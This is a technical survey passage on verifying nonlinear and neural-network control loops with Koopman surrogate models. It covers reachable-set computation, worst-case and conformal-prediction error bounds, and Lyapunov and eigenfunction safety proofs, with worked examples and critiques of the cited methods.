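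Bak and colleagues measured the error by simulating both systems from the corners and centre of each initial set. The largest relative error was below 1% for three of the systems and 5.76% for Roessler. This covers only a handful of trajectories, and others starting elsewhere in the set could have larger errors. They don't expect guaranteed error bounds for black-box systems, but they consider statistical bounds possible.

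Whether such errors matter depends on how close the unsafe set is. For the coupled oscillators, the largest measured error was 0.015, less than the 0.05 by which the unsafe boundary moved between neighbouring instances. For Roessler, the boundary moved by 0.025 between instances. The model reached the unsafe set between times 2.81 and 2.93 in the instances for which Bak and colleagues give times. At the nearest times they measured, the largest error was 0.095 (time 2.4) and 0.41 (time 3.6). The model could therefore be wrong by several boundary steps when it enters the unsafe set, so for instances near the limit between safe and unsafe, its result is weak evidence about the Roessler system itself.

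### Random features and polynomial zonotopes

The 2021 models used hand-picked observables: polynomials in the state, sines and cosines of time, and products of these. Potomkin describes a more systematic choice, *random Fourier features*. Besides the state variables, the observables are

g_i(x) = √2 · cos(ω_iᵀx + b_i)

with a random frequency vector ω_i and a random shift b_i between 0 and 2π. The idea comes from kernel methods in machine learning, which compare states x and y through a similarity function such as

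k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/(2ℓ²))

This function implicitly corresponds to infinitely many observables. A verifier needs an explicit and finite list, and the average of g_i(x)g_i(y) over many random features approaches k(x, y). The user chooses the number of features and the length ℓ, which sets how quickly the similarity falls off with distance. (Potomkin gives the variance of the frequencies as ℓ², but for this kernel it has to be 1/ℓ².)

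With about as many observables as before, the random-feature models were more accurate for Roessler and the steam governor. For the other two systems, the hand-picked observables were better over the original horizon of two time units. But over ten time units, predictions from the hand-picked observables went in a completely different direction from the true trajectories, while the random-feature models stayed accurate.

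Cosines of several variables are hard for dReal, and with these observables neither of the dReal-based methods could decide the biological model. Potomkin therefore uses an algorithm that lifts the initial set with Taylor models and needs no such solver. If the argument of a cosine varies by ±0.2, a polynomial of degree 2 approximates the cosine with an error of at most 0.0013, and one of degree 4 with an error of less than 0.000003.

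The algorithm then rewrites the Taylor model as a polynomial zonotope, whose terms may contain powers and products of the β's. In the example, x₁ = 0.45 + 0.05β₁ gives

x₁² = 0.2025 + 0.045β₁ + 0.0025β₁²

which is exact. Matrix multiplication changes only the coefficients, so the curved shape survives every step without further approximation.

Checking a curved set against U is harder than propagating it. For each step, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

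1. Enclose the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary zonotope. If this doesn't intersect U, the model is safe at that step.
2. Otherwise, find the values of the β's at which the zonotope goes furthest into U. They correspond to a concrete starting state, because the polynomial zonotope still expresses everything in terms of the initial β's.
3. Run the model from that state. If it enters U, the model is unsafe.
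4. If it doesn't, split the polynomial zonotope in two and check each part. When splitting no longer helps, start again with Taylor polynomials of higher degree.

Suppose the limit in the example is 0.2955 instead of 0.31. The ordinary zonotope allows sums up to 0.2960, so the first check fails. The worst candidate is x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, but from there the model reaches only 0.2948. Splitting the range of β₁ at zero lowers the bound to 0.2951, which proves the requirement.

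Potomkin's rule chooses which β to split using only the terms with higher powers, so it selects β₁ here. The earlier rule of splitting the widest variable would rank x₁ and x₂ equally, although splitting x₂ gains nothing because it enters the sum linearly.

This algorithm was the fastest of the methods compared on every benchmark instance, often by orders of magnitude. Its run time hardly depended on the position of the unsafe set, because it spent most of the time lifting the initial set. Potomkin states that the algorithm always terminates, since Taylor models converge to the exact lifting as their degree grows. However, if the exact set touches U at a single point, no enclosure can exclude that point, and the algorithm may keep splitting forever without testing it.

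A later version of the work, *Reachability of Koopman linearized systems using explicit kernel approximation and polynomial zonotope refinement* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025), adds features based on Gaussian quadrature, which approximates an integral by a weighted sum over chosen points. It also reweights the features according to the data, which cuts their number by a factor of roughly two to three at comparable accuracy. With a third as many observables, the matrix has about a ninth as many entries, and lifting requires enclosing fewer nonlinear functions.

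Errors in the model matter more when the enclosure of its states is tighter. If the one-neuron network u = −0.3·tanh(x₂) replaces the linear controller in the example but the old matrix is kept as a surrogate, the calculation above is unchanged and proves that the surrogate stays below 0.2955. Yet from x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, the loop with the network reaches 0.2959 and violates the requirement. The box enclosure would not have led to the false conclusion that this loop meets the requirement, but only because its slack happened to be larger than the model's error.

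### Neural encoders and decoders

When a neural network computes the observables, lifting a set requires bounding the network's outputs over that set, and mapping back through a learned decoder η requires bounding the decoder's outputs too. Nath and colleagues do both with bound propagation. They combine the encoder, the linear steps and the decoder into one computation, so the linear bounds on the prediction are functions of the initial state, like the slanted enclosure of x₁². Each nonlinear activation still loosens the bounds.

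They justify the method by counting the nonlinear operations that must be bounded. Direct verification must bound the plant and the controller at every step, so T steps require 2T operations. The Koopman model requires bounding only the encoder and the decoder to reach any one step, so step 100 takes 2 operations instead of 200. Checking all 100 steps takes one encoding and 100 decodings, but the over-approximation error from one decoding does not carry over to the next.

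The count treats each network as a single operation, however many neurons it has. An encoder with three layers of 128 neurons contains 384 activations, which may be more than the plant and controller combined. The saving is therefore greatest over long horizons, where direct verification repeats its approximations many times.

It also depends on the controller. Nath and colleagues do not verify an existing neural policy. They design a controller that follows a reference trajectory and is linear in the lifted state:

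u_t = u_t^ref − G_t(z_t − z_t^ref)

Here z_t^ref is the lifted reference state, u_t^ref the planned input and G_t a matrix of gains. Inserting this into z_{t+1} = Az_t + Bu_t leaves only linear operations and known constants. With an arbitrary network π(x) in the loop instead, the number of nonlinear operations would again grow with T.

On the real machine, the controller measures the state and encodes it again at every step. The model encodes only the initial state and then uses the matrix to compute each later z_t. If the matrix is slightly wrong, z_t drifts from the encoding of the true state, so the model and the machine also receive different commands. An imperfect decoder adds error even if the matrix is exact. Nath and colleagues prove that their sets contain every decoded trajectory of the model. They treat the distance to the real trajectories as a separate problem and enlarge the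 sets with a statistical error bound to account for it.

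## Worst-case bounds on the error of a Koopman model

The sets computed in the lifted space apply to the real loop only after they are enlarged by a bound on the model's error that holds at every state the loop can visit. Test data alone cannot establish this bound, which requires either the equations of the system or an assumption about how the system behaves between the data points.

### Sources of error

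A learned model with encoder ψ, matrix A and decoder η predicts η(Aψ(x)) as the next state. If L_η is the decoder's Lipschitz constant, the one-step error satisfies

|F(x) − η(Aψ(x))| ≤ |F(x) − η(ψ(F(x)))| + L_η · |ψ(F(x)) − Aψ(x)|

The first term, the *decoding error*, would remain even if the matrix predicted the lifted state perfectly, but it is zero when the state variables are among the observables. The second term contains the residual in the lifted space, which has two causes.

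One source of error is having too few observables, or the wrong ones. If the list is not closed, even the best matrix leaves a *projection error*. In the two-state loop with the network u = −0.3·tanh(x₂), the observables x₁, x₂ and x₁² leave an error of about 0.0028 somewhere on |x₂| ≤ 0.5, however many samples an engineer collects.

The other source of error is too little data. Least squares on a finite sample finds a matrix that differs from the best one, and this *estimation error* shrinks as the sample grows. According to Mezić and colleagues, the number of independent samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the number of observables, so doubling the list to reduce the projection error takes about four times as much data. But if the list is closed, very few samples are enough. With the linear controller u = −0.3x₂, three suitable pairs of states determine the 3 ×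 3 matrix exactly.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Least squares and most training methods minimise an average squared error. A mean squared error of 0.002 allows a fifth of all predictions to have errors of 0.1, since 0.2 · 0.1² = 0.002, or 0.2% of them to have errors of 1. A closed loop that settles in the region where those larger errors occur could encounter them most of the time.

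The theory of EDMD has the same limitation. Mezić and colleagues explain that, for ordinary lists of observables, it bounds the average error over the domain. If the list is closed, there is no projection error, so pointwise bounds follow.

The mean squared error bounds the largest error only if there is a known limit on how quickly the error changes from one state to the next. For example, if a single state variable x lies between 0 and 1 and the error changes by at most L per unit of x, a peak of height h adds at least h³/(3L) to the mean squared error, because the error must fall gradually away from the peak. If the mean squared error is 0.002, the peak is at most 0.18 for L = 1 and 0.39 for L = 10.

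Mathiesen and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a term to the training loss for the largest error in each batch of samples, which they say greatly improves sample efficiency. But this term still covers the error only at sampled states.

### What kernel methods need for a uniform bound

*Kernel EDMD* uses one observable for each recorded state x_i, namely the similarity k(x_i, x) between x_i and the current state. For some kernels, Mezić and colleagues give a bound that holds at every state of the domain. The error in predicting an observable g is at most

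(C₁ · h_Y^{s+1/2} + C₂ · h_X^{s+1/2}) · ‖g‖

Here h_X is the *fill distance*, the largest distance from any state in the domain to the nearest recorded one, and h_Y is the same quantity for the recorded next states. The number s describes how smooth the kernel is, and ‖g‖ measures the size and roughness of g. The bound rests on several conditions:

- The samples must leave no large gaps. With s = 1, halving the bound takes about 6 times as many samples for four state variables and 256 times as many for twelve.
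- The dynamics must be smooth. For n state variables, F needs more than (n + 1)/2 + s bounded derivatives, so at least four if n = 4 and s = 1.
- The Koopman operator must map the kernel's space of functions into itself. This holds for the Wendland and Matérn kernels when the dynamics are smooth enough.
- Someone has to find the constants C₁ and C₂. They depend on how strongly the Koopman operator can amplify functions in that space, and so on the unknown dynamics.

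The second condition rules out most loops with a ReLU network, because the network's kinks make F non-differentiable. A loop with a tanh network and a smooth plant satisfies the condition, but large weights make the network's higher derivatives large, which increases the constants.

The third condition appears to fail for the Gaussian kernel unless the dynamics are linear. The random Fourier features used in some of the reachability work approximate this kernel, so the bound does not cover those models, even if they predict well.

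Kernel EDMD also produces large models, with as many observables as samples. The time to fit a model grows with the cube of the number of samples unless one approximates further.

### Known dynamics: certifying the model region by region

If the equations are available, a computer can compare them with the model everywhere. The difficulty is that the comparison mixes a neural network with sines, products and exponentials, and verifiers for networks generally accept only linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore replace the equations, not the network, by something linear. They cover the domain with boxes and treat each box as follows:

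1. Expand the true dynamics around the centre c of the box, F(x) ≈ F(c) + J(x − c), where J is the matrix of first derivatives at c. Compute an interval that contains the remainder. If M bounds the second derivatives, the remainder is at most ½M|x − c|².
2. If this interval is wider than the tolerance ε, split the box without looking at the network.
3. Otherwise, ask a network verifier (they use one called Marabou) whether the model can differ from the linear function by more than the remainder and ε allow. If it cannot, the box is certified.
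4. If it can, check the state it found against the true dynamics, and split the box if the counterexample is spurious.

Splitting the interval into boxes quickly tightens the error bound for the earlier one-state loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8·tanh(x) and its surrogate 0.4x. On |x| ≤ 0.5, the largest true difference is 0.0303. A single box gives a bound of 0.073, two boxes give 0.034 and four give 0.0307. Halving a box cuts the remainder by a factor of four.

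The method handles each output separately and gives priority to splitting along the variables that contribute most to the remainder. An output that depends linearly on the state has no remainder, so its boxes need splitting only where the network is hard to check. When F is itself a ReLU network, it has no second derivatives, so bound propagation supplies the linear functions instead. A Lipschitz constant is enough in principle but gives loose bounds.

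Most of the tests use ordinary networks that approximate the right-hand side of a differential equation. The table compares the times with those of dReal, which the previous method for this problem used.

| System | Inputs to the network | Small network | Small network, dReal | 3 × 64 neurons | 3 × 64 neurons, dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.02 s | 0.02 s | 0.56 s | 459 s |
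| Jet engine | 2 | 4.35 s | 27.2 s | 19.3 s | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 0.18 s | 39.4 s | 69.5 s | over 1 hour |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | not tested | not tested | 48.8 s | over 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | not tested | not tested | 94.5 s | over 1 hour |

Mathiesen and colleagues certified the whole domain in every case. The larger networks also met tighter tolerances of 0.007 instead of 0.097 for the water tank and 0.06 instead of 0.105 for the steam governor.

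They also tested a Koopman autoencoder. It takes an initial state, encodes it, applies the matrix up to 50 times and decodes every result, so its output is a whole trajectory of 51 states. The system is

ẋ₁ = −0.05x₁, ẋ₂ = −(x₂ − x₁²)

with both variables between −0.5 and 0.5 at the start and steps of 0.02 time units. On the validation data, the mean squared error was 0.002. With a tolerance of 0.1 for every predicted coordinate, the check took 162.6 seconds, certified 99.03% of the initial states and found 29 counterexamples. These came from only two initial states, both near a corner of the domain, where training data tend to be sparse. Each of them violated the tolerance in many coordinates of its trajectory.

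The failures in the corner come from training, not from the Koopman approach. The observables x₁, x₂ and x₁² are closed under this system's dynamics, so an exact linear model with three coordinates exists. The 99.03% figure may understate how much of the domain meets the error bound, because the method stops splitting a box once it finds a real counterexample in it.

The bound covers the whole trajectory, so if the initial set avoids the uncertified corner, one can inflate each of the 50 predicted sets by 0.1 without accumulating error from step to step. But 0.1 is a fifth of the domain's half-width, and the guarantee ends after step 50.

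This test was also unusually easy because the differential equation has an exact solution, which gave Mathiesen and colleagues a formula for the true state at each step. For most systems, one would first have to enclose the true solution over all 50 steps, which is the problem the surrogate was meant to avoid. A one-step comparison does not require this enclosure if the plant is given in discrete time.

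The test system has no controller. With a neural controller π, the linear functions would have to enclose f(x, π(x)), and bound propagation through π can provide such functions. The original network must then be bounded over the whole domain, but only once, since the same certified model can be reused for many initial sets and requirements. Whether this is practical depends on the network. The compression check that took 89 hours was a comparison of this kind, with only three inputs.

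### Unknown dynamics: filling the gaps between samples

Without the system's equations, one can still measure the model's error at each recorded state. For each number of prediction steps, Naderi and colleagues collect the errors from every recorded starting state and enclose them in a box.

To cover the states in between, they use a *covering radius* h, which is the fill distance applied to pairs of states and inputs. Every pair that the system visits is within h of a recorded pair. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error at an unrecorded pair is at most L·h larger than at the nearest recorded pair.

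This can be tested on the one-state tanh loop. Suppose the surrogate is 0.4x and the data consist of ten samples at −0.45, −0.35, …, 0.45, so every point in |x| ≤ 0.5 is within h = 0.05 of a sample. The largest observed error is 0.0225, which is less than the true maximum of 0.0303. The error's slope is at most 0.171 on this interval, so the corrected bound is 0.0225 + 0.171 · 0.05 = 0.0310, which is above the true maximum.

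But the value 0.171 comes from the equations. Someone with only the ten samples would have to estimate the slope from neighbouring points, and the steepest pair gives 0.116. The bound then becomes 0.0283, which is wrong. Without noise, such an estimate cannot exceed the true Lipschitz constant, because it is the largest slope among finitely many pairs.

Naderi and colleagues estimate both L and h from the data, following an earlier method. Their theorem assumes a valid L and h, so the guarantee depends on whether these estimates are valid.

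The theorem's proof also has gaps of its own:

- It bounds the change in the true dynamics between neighbouring pairs by L·h, but the box that the algorithm adds extends only L·h/2 in each direction.
- L is the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics f, whereas the argument needs that of the error, the difference between f and the model. If f were constant, L would be zero, and the method would add nothing even for a model that is right at the samples and wrong between them.
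- The same box serves for every number of steps. Two trajectories that start h apart can be L^k·h apart after k steps, which for L = 1.2 and k = 20 is 38 times the initial distance.

The first is easy to fix by doubling the box. For the second, one can use the sum of the Lipschitz constants of f and the model, which is safe but large, or a bound on the error's own Lipschitz constant, which is small for a good model but harder to justify. The third could be avoided by inflating after every step with a one-step bound, but errors would then accumulate.

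The experiments cover a simulated chemical reactor, a second simulated system with exponential terms in the inputs, and a small racing robot called JetRacer. The robot's state is its position and heading, and its inputs are linear and angular velocity. The model uses eight observables, including the sine and cosine of the heading, plus seven terms that involve the inputs. Naderi and colleagues plot the reachable sets for the robot's recorded data and report that they are much smaller over long horizons than those from an earlier data-driven method that fits linear models without lifting.

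The smaller sets are plausible, since a turning vehicle's motion is far from linear in its heading and the observables account for that. But a method can also get smaller sets by leaving out part of the error, so tightness alone does not show that the sets are better. The sets contained all the randomly sampled states in the two simulations, which is a useful check but covers only those runs. The robot's inputs come from a given set of possible inputs, and no neural controller is involved.

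*Conformance* gives a weaker guarantee but needs no constants. It adds an error set to the model, just large enough for the model to reproduce every recorded trajectory. Kochdumper and Bak applied this approach to Koopman models in 2022. The guarantee covers only the recorded trajectories. In the tanh example, an error set of ±0.0225 is enough to reproduce all ten samples, but not the step from x = 0.5, where the error is 0.0303. Conformal prediction can give a probability that a new trajectory will stay within such a set.

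### Errors that vanish at the equilibrium

All the bounds so far have a constant ε, which limits what they can prove over unlimited time. In the one-state tanh loop, the inflated sets stopped shrinking at a half-width of 0.0505 because the bound allows an error of 0.0303 even at x = 0, where the surrogate is exact. The bound therefore cannot show that the true loop converges to zero.

A *proportional bound* allows less error near the equilibrium. For a model with residual r(x, u), it has the form

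|r(x, u)| ≤ c_x|x| + c_u|u|

If the controller satisfies |π(x)| ≤ L_π|x|, the closed-loop residual is at most c|x|, where c = c_x + c_u·L_π. A network with a large L_π therefore loosens the bound even when the plant model is good.

Convergence proofs usually use a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step. Suppose that V decreases by at least a|x| per step along the surrogate G, and that V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance. For the true loop F,

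V(F(x)) ≤ V(G(x)) + L_V · |F(x) − G(x)| ≤ V(x) − a|x| + L_V · c|x|

So V also decreases along the true loop if L_V·c < a. Since V can't become negative, the sum of all the decreases is finite, and |x| must tend to zero. The bound on the residual has to hold throughout the run, which it does if the loop starts in a set V ≤ v that lies inside the domain D, because V never rises above v.

For the tanh loop, take V(x) = |x|. The surrogate 0.4x decreases it by 0.6|x| per step. The error is 0.8|x − tanh(x)|, and its ratio to |x| is largest at the ends of the interval:

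c = 0.8 · (1 − tanh(0.5)/0.5) ≈ 0.0606

Since 0.0606 is far below 0.6, |x| decreases by at least 0.539|x| per step in the true loop. Under the network's control, the state converges to zero from any start with |x| ≤ 0.5, and after 20 steps |x| is less than a millionth of its initial value.

The same argument works on larger intervals. At |x| = 3.9, c is 0.595, just below 0.6. It reaches 0.6 at about |x| = 4, which is also where the true loop stops converging. In this example, the surrogate gives the entire region from which the network can stabilise the plant.

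A proportional bound requires the model and the loop to have the same equilibrium, but trained networks rarely output exactly zero at the intended equilibrium. If the network in the example were off by 0.001, the true loop would settle at about x = 0.0017 and the residual at zero would be 0.001, so no value of c would work. One can move the origin to the true equilibrium, if it is known, or use the mixed bound 0.0606|x| + 0.001. This gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.4606|x| + 0.001, which proves convergence to within 0.0019 of the intended state, close enough for most machines.

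### A Lyapunov function from Koopman coordinates

In several dimensions, it is natural to build V from eigenfunctions of the Koopman operator. An *eigenfunction* is an observable φ that one step multiplies by a fixed number λ, its eigenvalue: φ(F(x)) = λφ(x). If |λ| < 1, then |φ| shrinks at every step. Mezić and colleagues describe Lyapunov functions built from weighted combinations of these absolute values, which work if the equilibrium is the only point where all the eigenfunctions are zero.

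The two-state loop with the linear controller has the eigenfunctions x₁, with eigenvalue 0.9, and q = x₂ + 0.82x₁², with eigenvalue 0.2, where 0.82 is 0.5/0.61 rounded. The larger of |x₁| and |q| therefore shrinks by at least 10% per step, so it can serve as V.

With the network u = −0.3·tanh(x₂) back in the loop, the next value of x₁ is unchanged, and the next value of q becomes 0.2q + r, where r = 0.3(x₂ − tanh(x₂)) is the residual. On |x₂| ≤ 1, |r| is at most 0.072|x₂|. For |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| is at most |q| + 0.82|x₁|, which is at most 1.82V, so |r| is at most 0.13V. The next value of |q| is then at most 0.33V, and that of |x₁| is at most 0.9V. V still shrinks by at least 10% per step, because the network's nonlinearity affects only the fast coordinate q, whose bound remains well below 0.9V.

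The set V ≤ 0.65 lies within |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1. It contains the initial set used earlier, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4, where V is at most 0.605. From all these states, the loop with the original network converges to zero, although the Koopman matrix describes a different controller. The proof uses only one fact about the network, the bound on r.

### SafEDMD: designing a controller around the error bound

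In the tanh examples, the constant c came from the equations. *Koopman-based control of nonlinear systems with closed-loop guarantees* (Strässer, Berberich and colleagues, 2024) obtains the model and part of the bound from data. Its method, SafEDMD (stability- and certificate-oriented EDMD), applies to plants with unknown equations of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where the input u enters linearly and x = 0 is an equilibrium when u = 0.

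The data come from separate experiments with constant inputs, one with no input and one for each input channel, with that channel set to 1. A regression for each experiment gives the matrices of a bilinear model. Ordinary EDMD could predict a small movement at the origin, which would make a proportional bound impossible. SafEDMD prevents this by fixing some entries of the matrices at zero, so the model is at rest wherever the plant is known to be at rest.

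With probability 1 − p over the choice of samples, the residual then satisfies

|r(x, u)| ≤ c_x|Φ(x)| + c_u|u|

for every x in the sampled region, where Φ(x) is the vector of non-constant observables. Since |Φ(x)| is at most a constant times |x|, this is a proportional bound in the state as well. Both c_x and c_u have two parts, for the estimation error and the projection error. With N samples per experiment, the estimation part shrinks like 1/√(pN), plus a term proportional to the square of the sampling period if the model is in discrete time.

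The theorem assumes a proportional bound on the projection error, and Strässer and colleagues describe its rigorous derivation as a challenging problem for future research. More data do not remove this assumption, so the guarantee for an unknown system cannot yet be derived from data alone. Kernel methods may provide the missing bound. Mezić and colleagues cite a uniform error bound for kernel EDMD that is proportional to the distance from the nearest recorded state, so it vanishes at the equilibrium if the equilibrium is among the samples. This bound requires the smoothness conditions above.

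Given c_x and c_u, SafEDMD searches jointly for a controller and a Lyapunov function V(x) = Φ(x)ᵀP⁻¹Φ(x) that decreases for every residual within the bound. The condition requires a matrix of polynomials to be a *sum of squares*, which guarantees that the matrix is never negative, and standard optimisation software can search for such a matrix. The proof of convergence covers the largest set V ≤ v inside the sampled region. The controller is a polynomial in the observables in continuous time and a ratio of polynomials in discrete time.

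The numerical example is a plant with ẋ₁ = −2x₁ and ẋ₂ = x₂ − x₁² + u, sampled at 200 random states in [−1, 1]² for each of two inputs. The first four observables are closed under the dynamics when there is no input. Strässer and colleagues added a fifth, x₁x₂, to break this closure and make the test more realistic. The new controllers had a much larger guaranteed region than earlier designs, which replaced the bilinear term with a cruder bound.

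For p = 0.05, they set both constants to 0.1 in continuous time and 0.006 in discrete time. They chose these as the largest values for which the earlier designs still worked, rather than computing them from the 200 samples. The rate 1/√(pN), which is 0.32 for N = 200 before any constant factor, suggests that the real values could be larger. If that factor were 1, a value of 0.1 would require 2,000 samples per experiment, and 0.006 about 560,000. The example therefore compares the design with its predecessors for a given error bound, but does not show that 200 samples justify the bound.

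SafEDMD designs a new controller rather than checking an existing one, as Nath and colleagues also do for their Koopman model. The sum-of-squares condition requires a polynomial or rational controller, so it can't be applied to a trained network. To check a given network π, one could keep the model, the error bound and V, set u = π(x), and use a network verifier to prove that V decreases. This would be difficult near the equilibrium, where the required decrease tends to zero but linear bounds on a box of finite size generally include some constant slack. That neighbourhood needs a separate argument, for example one that bounds the network's slope, as in the tanh loop.

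### Ruling out an unsafe set at any time

Eigenfunctions can also prove safety without a Lyapunov function and without computing a single reachable set. Ding and Deka (2024), in *Time-to-reach Bounds for Verification of Dynamical Systems Using the Koopman Spectrum*, ask at which times a trajectory could possibly get from the initial set to a target set. The idea carries over directly to discrete steps. After k steps, an eigenfunction φ has exactly λ^k times its initial value. If |φ| lies between a₀ and b₀ on the initial set and between a_U and b_U on the unsafe set, and λ is between 0 and 1, a trajectory can be in the unsafe set at step k only if

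ln(a₀/b_U)/ln(1/λ) ≤ k ≤ ln(b₀/a_U)/ln(1/λ)

Each eigenfunction gives an interval of this kind. If the intervals have no common point, no trajectory from the initial set ever reaches the unsafe set.

In this example, the two-state loop with the linear controller starts in the same initial set as before, and the unsafe set has x₁ between 0.2 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.2. For the state to be in the unsafe set at step k, the bounds on x₁, with λ = 0.9, require k to be between 4.5 and 8.7, and those on q, with λ = 0.2, require k to be between 0.34 and 0.94. These ranges do not overlap. The fast coordinate q leaves its range of unsafe values well before the slow coordinate x₁ enters its own, so the loop is safe for all time.

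With the tanh network in the loop, x₁ is still an exact eigenfunction, but q is not. Even if the largest possible residual is added at each step, |q| stays below 0.02 from the fourth step on, while every point in the unsafe set has |q| of at least 0.13. The original network therefore also never enters the unsafe set.

If the intervals do overlap, the comparison is inconclusive, because each eigenfunction captures only one aspect of the state. Ding and Deka tighten the result by adding more eigenfunctions. Products of eigenfunctions are also eigenfunctions, so there are infinitely many, but a few principal ones are enough to bound all of these products. Finding the tightest interval then becomes a set of linear programs whose number of variables grows only linearly with the number of state variables. The target set may be non-convex or consist of separate pieces, since the method uses only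 the largest and smallest values of each eigenfunction on it.

The method applies to systems without a free input, so a loop with a fixed network qualifies if it meets the other assumptions. The dynamics must be continuously differentiable, which again excludes most ReLU networks. The loop also needs an equilibrium at which every mode of the linearised dynamics grows or decays, and neither set may contain that equilibrium. Ding and Deka infer from this that the eigenfunctions are never zero on the two sets, but an eigenfunction can be zero away from the equilibrium, as x₁ is along the whole line x₁ = 0. If a set touches such a line, the corresponding interval lacks an upper or lower bound and may exclude little.

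In practice, the eigenfunctions can usually only be approximated, and an error in them could produce a false proof. A proportional bound again prevents this. If |φ(F(x)) − λφ(x)| ≤ c|φ(x)| along the whole trajectory, then |φ| changes by a factor between λ − c and λ + c at each step, which widens the interval. With c = 0.02 for both eigenfunctions, the intervals in the example become 3.7 to 11.0 and 0.3 to 1.01, which still do not overlap. The bound is hard to satisfy because the error must be zero wherever φ is zero, not only at the equilibrium.

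EDMD estimates eigenfunctions from data, but some of them correspond to nothing in the real system. Mezić and colleagues warn of *spurious eigenvalues*, which the estimates converge to as observables are added but which the true operator does not have. For a Duffing oscillator, a model with 600 observables fitted to 10,000 samples gave 600 eigenvalues, of which only 75 were larger than 0.01. They describe only a comparatively small fraction of the computed eigenvalues as meaningful. A verifier would have to separately bound the error of each eigenfunction it uses, by one of the methods above.

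## Statistical bounds on the error from sampled trajectories

Worst-case bounds on a surrogate's error require either the system's equations or a constant that data cannot confirm, such as a Lipschitz constant. *Conformal prediction* computes a bound from recorded errors without either. The error on a new trajectory stays within this bound with a chosen probability, provided the trajectory comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

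### From error trajectories to one bound

The usual version, *split* conformal prediction, uses separate data for training the surrogate and for calibrating the bound. For a closed loop, it works as follows:

1. Draw K starting states independently from a fixed distribution over the initial set.
2. From each start, run the true loop and the surrogate for T steps and record the difference at every step.
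3. Reduce each error trajectory to a single number, its *score*. The simplest score is the largest error at any step.
4. Choose the probability δ with which the bound may fail. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the bound C.
5. Compute the surrogate's reachable sets from the whole initial set and inflate each of them by C.

A new trajectory then stays inside the inflated sets at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, because its score comes from the same distribution as the K recorded ones and is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 ranks. The argument only requires the scores to be *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent runs satisfy this, but successive errors within one run generally do not, so a whole trajectory counts as one sample.

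For K = 100 and δ = 0.01, the position is ⌈99.99⌉ = 100, so C is the largest of the 100 scores. A new score exceeds C only if it is the largest of all 101, which has probability 1/101. With 98 trajectories, the position would be ⌈98.01⌉ = 99, but there is no 99th score. Fewer than 99 trajectories therefore give no finite bound at the 99% level.

In the one-state tanh loop with the surrogate 0.4x, 100 starting states are drawn uniformly at random from |x| ≤ 0.5. The error grows as the starting state moves away from zero, so C is the error from the outermost sample, which lies on average at |x| = 0.495. The largest error from that point is 0.0295, just below the worst case of 0.0303.

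A single C for all steps and coordinates can be larger than some of them need, because errors in a velocity may be far larger than errors in an angle. In *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, Nath and colleagues therefore divide each error by the largest error at the same step and coordinate in a separate set of runs. The score is the largest of these ratios, and multiplying C by each divisor gives a separate bound for each step and coordinate. In the tanh loop, the bounds for the first three steps become about 0.0295, 0.0149 and 0.0062. The third inflated set has a half-width of 0.0382, close to the true 0.0384, whereas inflation at every step gave 0.0793.

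The divisors have to come from runs separate from the calibration runs. Otherwise, every calibration score would be at most 1, but a new trajectory's score could be larger, so the scores would no longer be exchangeable.

Using one score per trajectory also requires much less data. A system with 12 state variables and 200 steps has 2,400 errors per trajectory. Bounding each error separately and adding up the failure probabilities would allow each bound to fail with a probability of only 0.01/2,400, which takes about 240,000 trajectories to establish. A one-step bound that holds with 99% probability doesn't give a useful guarantee for the whole trajectory, since the failure probabilities over 200 steps add up to 200%.

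### What the 99% averages over

The promised 99% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new trajectories. An engineer normally has only one calibration set, and if its 100 starts happen to miss the difficult states, the bound will be too small. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, give the distribution of the coverage, the probability that a new trajectory meets the bound from a given calibration set. For continuous scores, K = 100 and δ = 0.01, it is Beta(100, 1), so the probability that the coverage is below c is c¹⁰⁰:

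- The coverage is below 99% with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.
- It is below 97% with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%.

Sampling more trajectories reduces this variation. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as δ(1 − δ)/(K + 2), so 1,000 trajectories give a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points instead of 1. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 samples for most purposes.

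One can also require coverage of at least 99% with a stated confidence. Using the largest of 299 calibration scores as the bound gives 95% confidence, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. There is then at most a 5% risk that an unlucky calibration set gives a bound with less than 99% coverage; otherwise, each new trajectory exceeds the bound with probability at most 1%.

With conformal prediction, an engineer must fix δ before looking at the scores. Dietrich and colleagues compare this method with the *holdout method*, which tests a finished reachable set on fresh trajectories and counts the failures. If 100 test runs produce no failures, the holdout method bounds the failure probability at 3.0% with 95% confidence. If the engineer instead uses conformal prediction and chooses δ after seeing the number of failures, the bound has to allow for every number that could have occurred, which raises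 it to 7.3%.

Choosing among several calibrated controllers causes a similar problem. If 20 controllers are each calibrated with 100 independent trajectories, the chance that at least one has coverage below 97% is about 62%. Picking the controller with the smallest error bound raises the chance of picking one with coverage below 97%. Recalibrating the chosen controller on new trajectories removes this bias.

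### ScaRe-Kro: a Koopman model with a conformal bound

Nath and colleagues' method, ScaRe-Kro, combines a conformal bound with a learned Koopman model. The model's encoder and decoder each have three hidden layers of 128 neurons, and the lifted state has between 10 and 38 coordinates. The learned lifting matters most for a simulated hopping robot, whose velocities jump when its foot hits the ground. A model with polynomials up to degree 3 diverged by the eighth step, while the neural model stayed accurate over three complete hops.

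The linear tracking controller follows a reference trajectory from a planner. Its gains come from a *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard calculation that minimises a weighted sum of squared tracking errors and input corrections.

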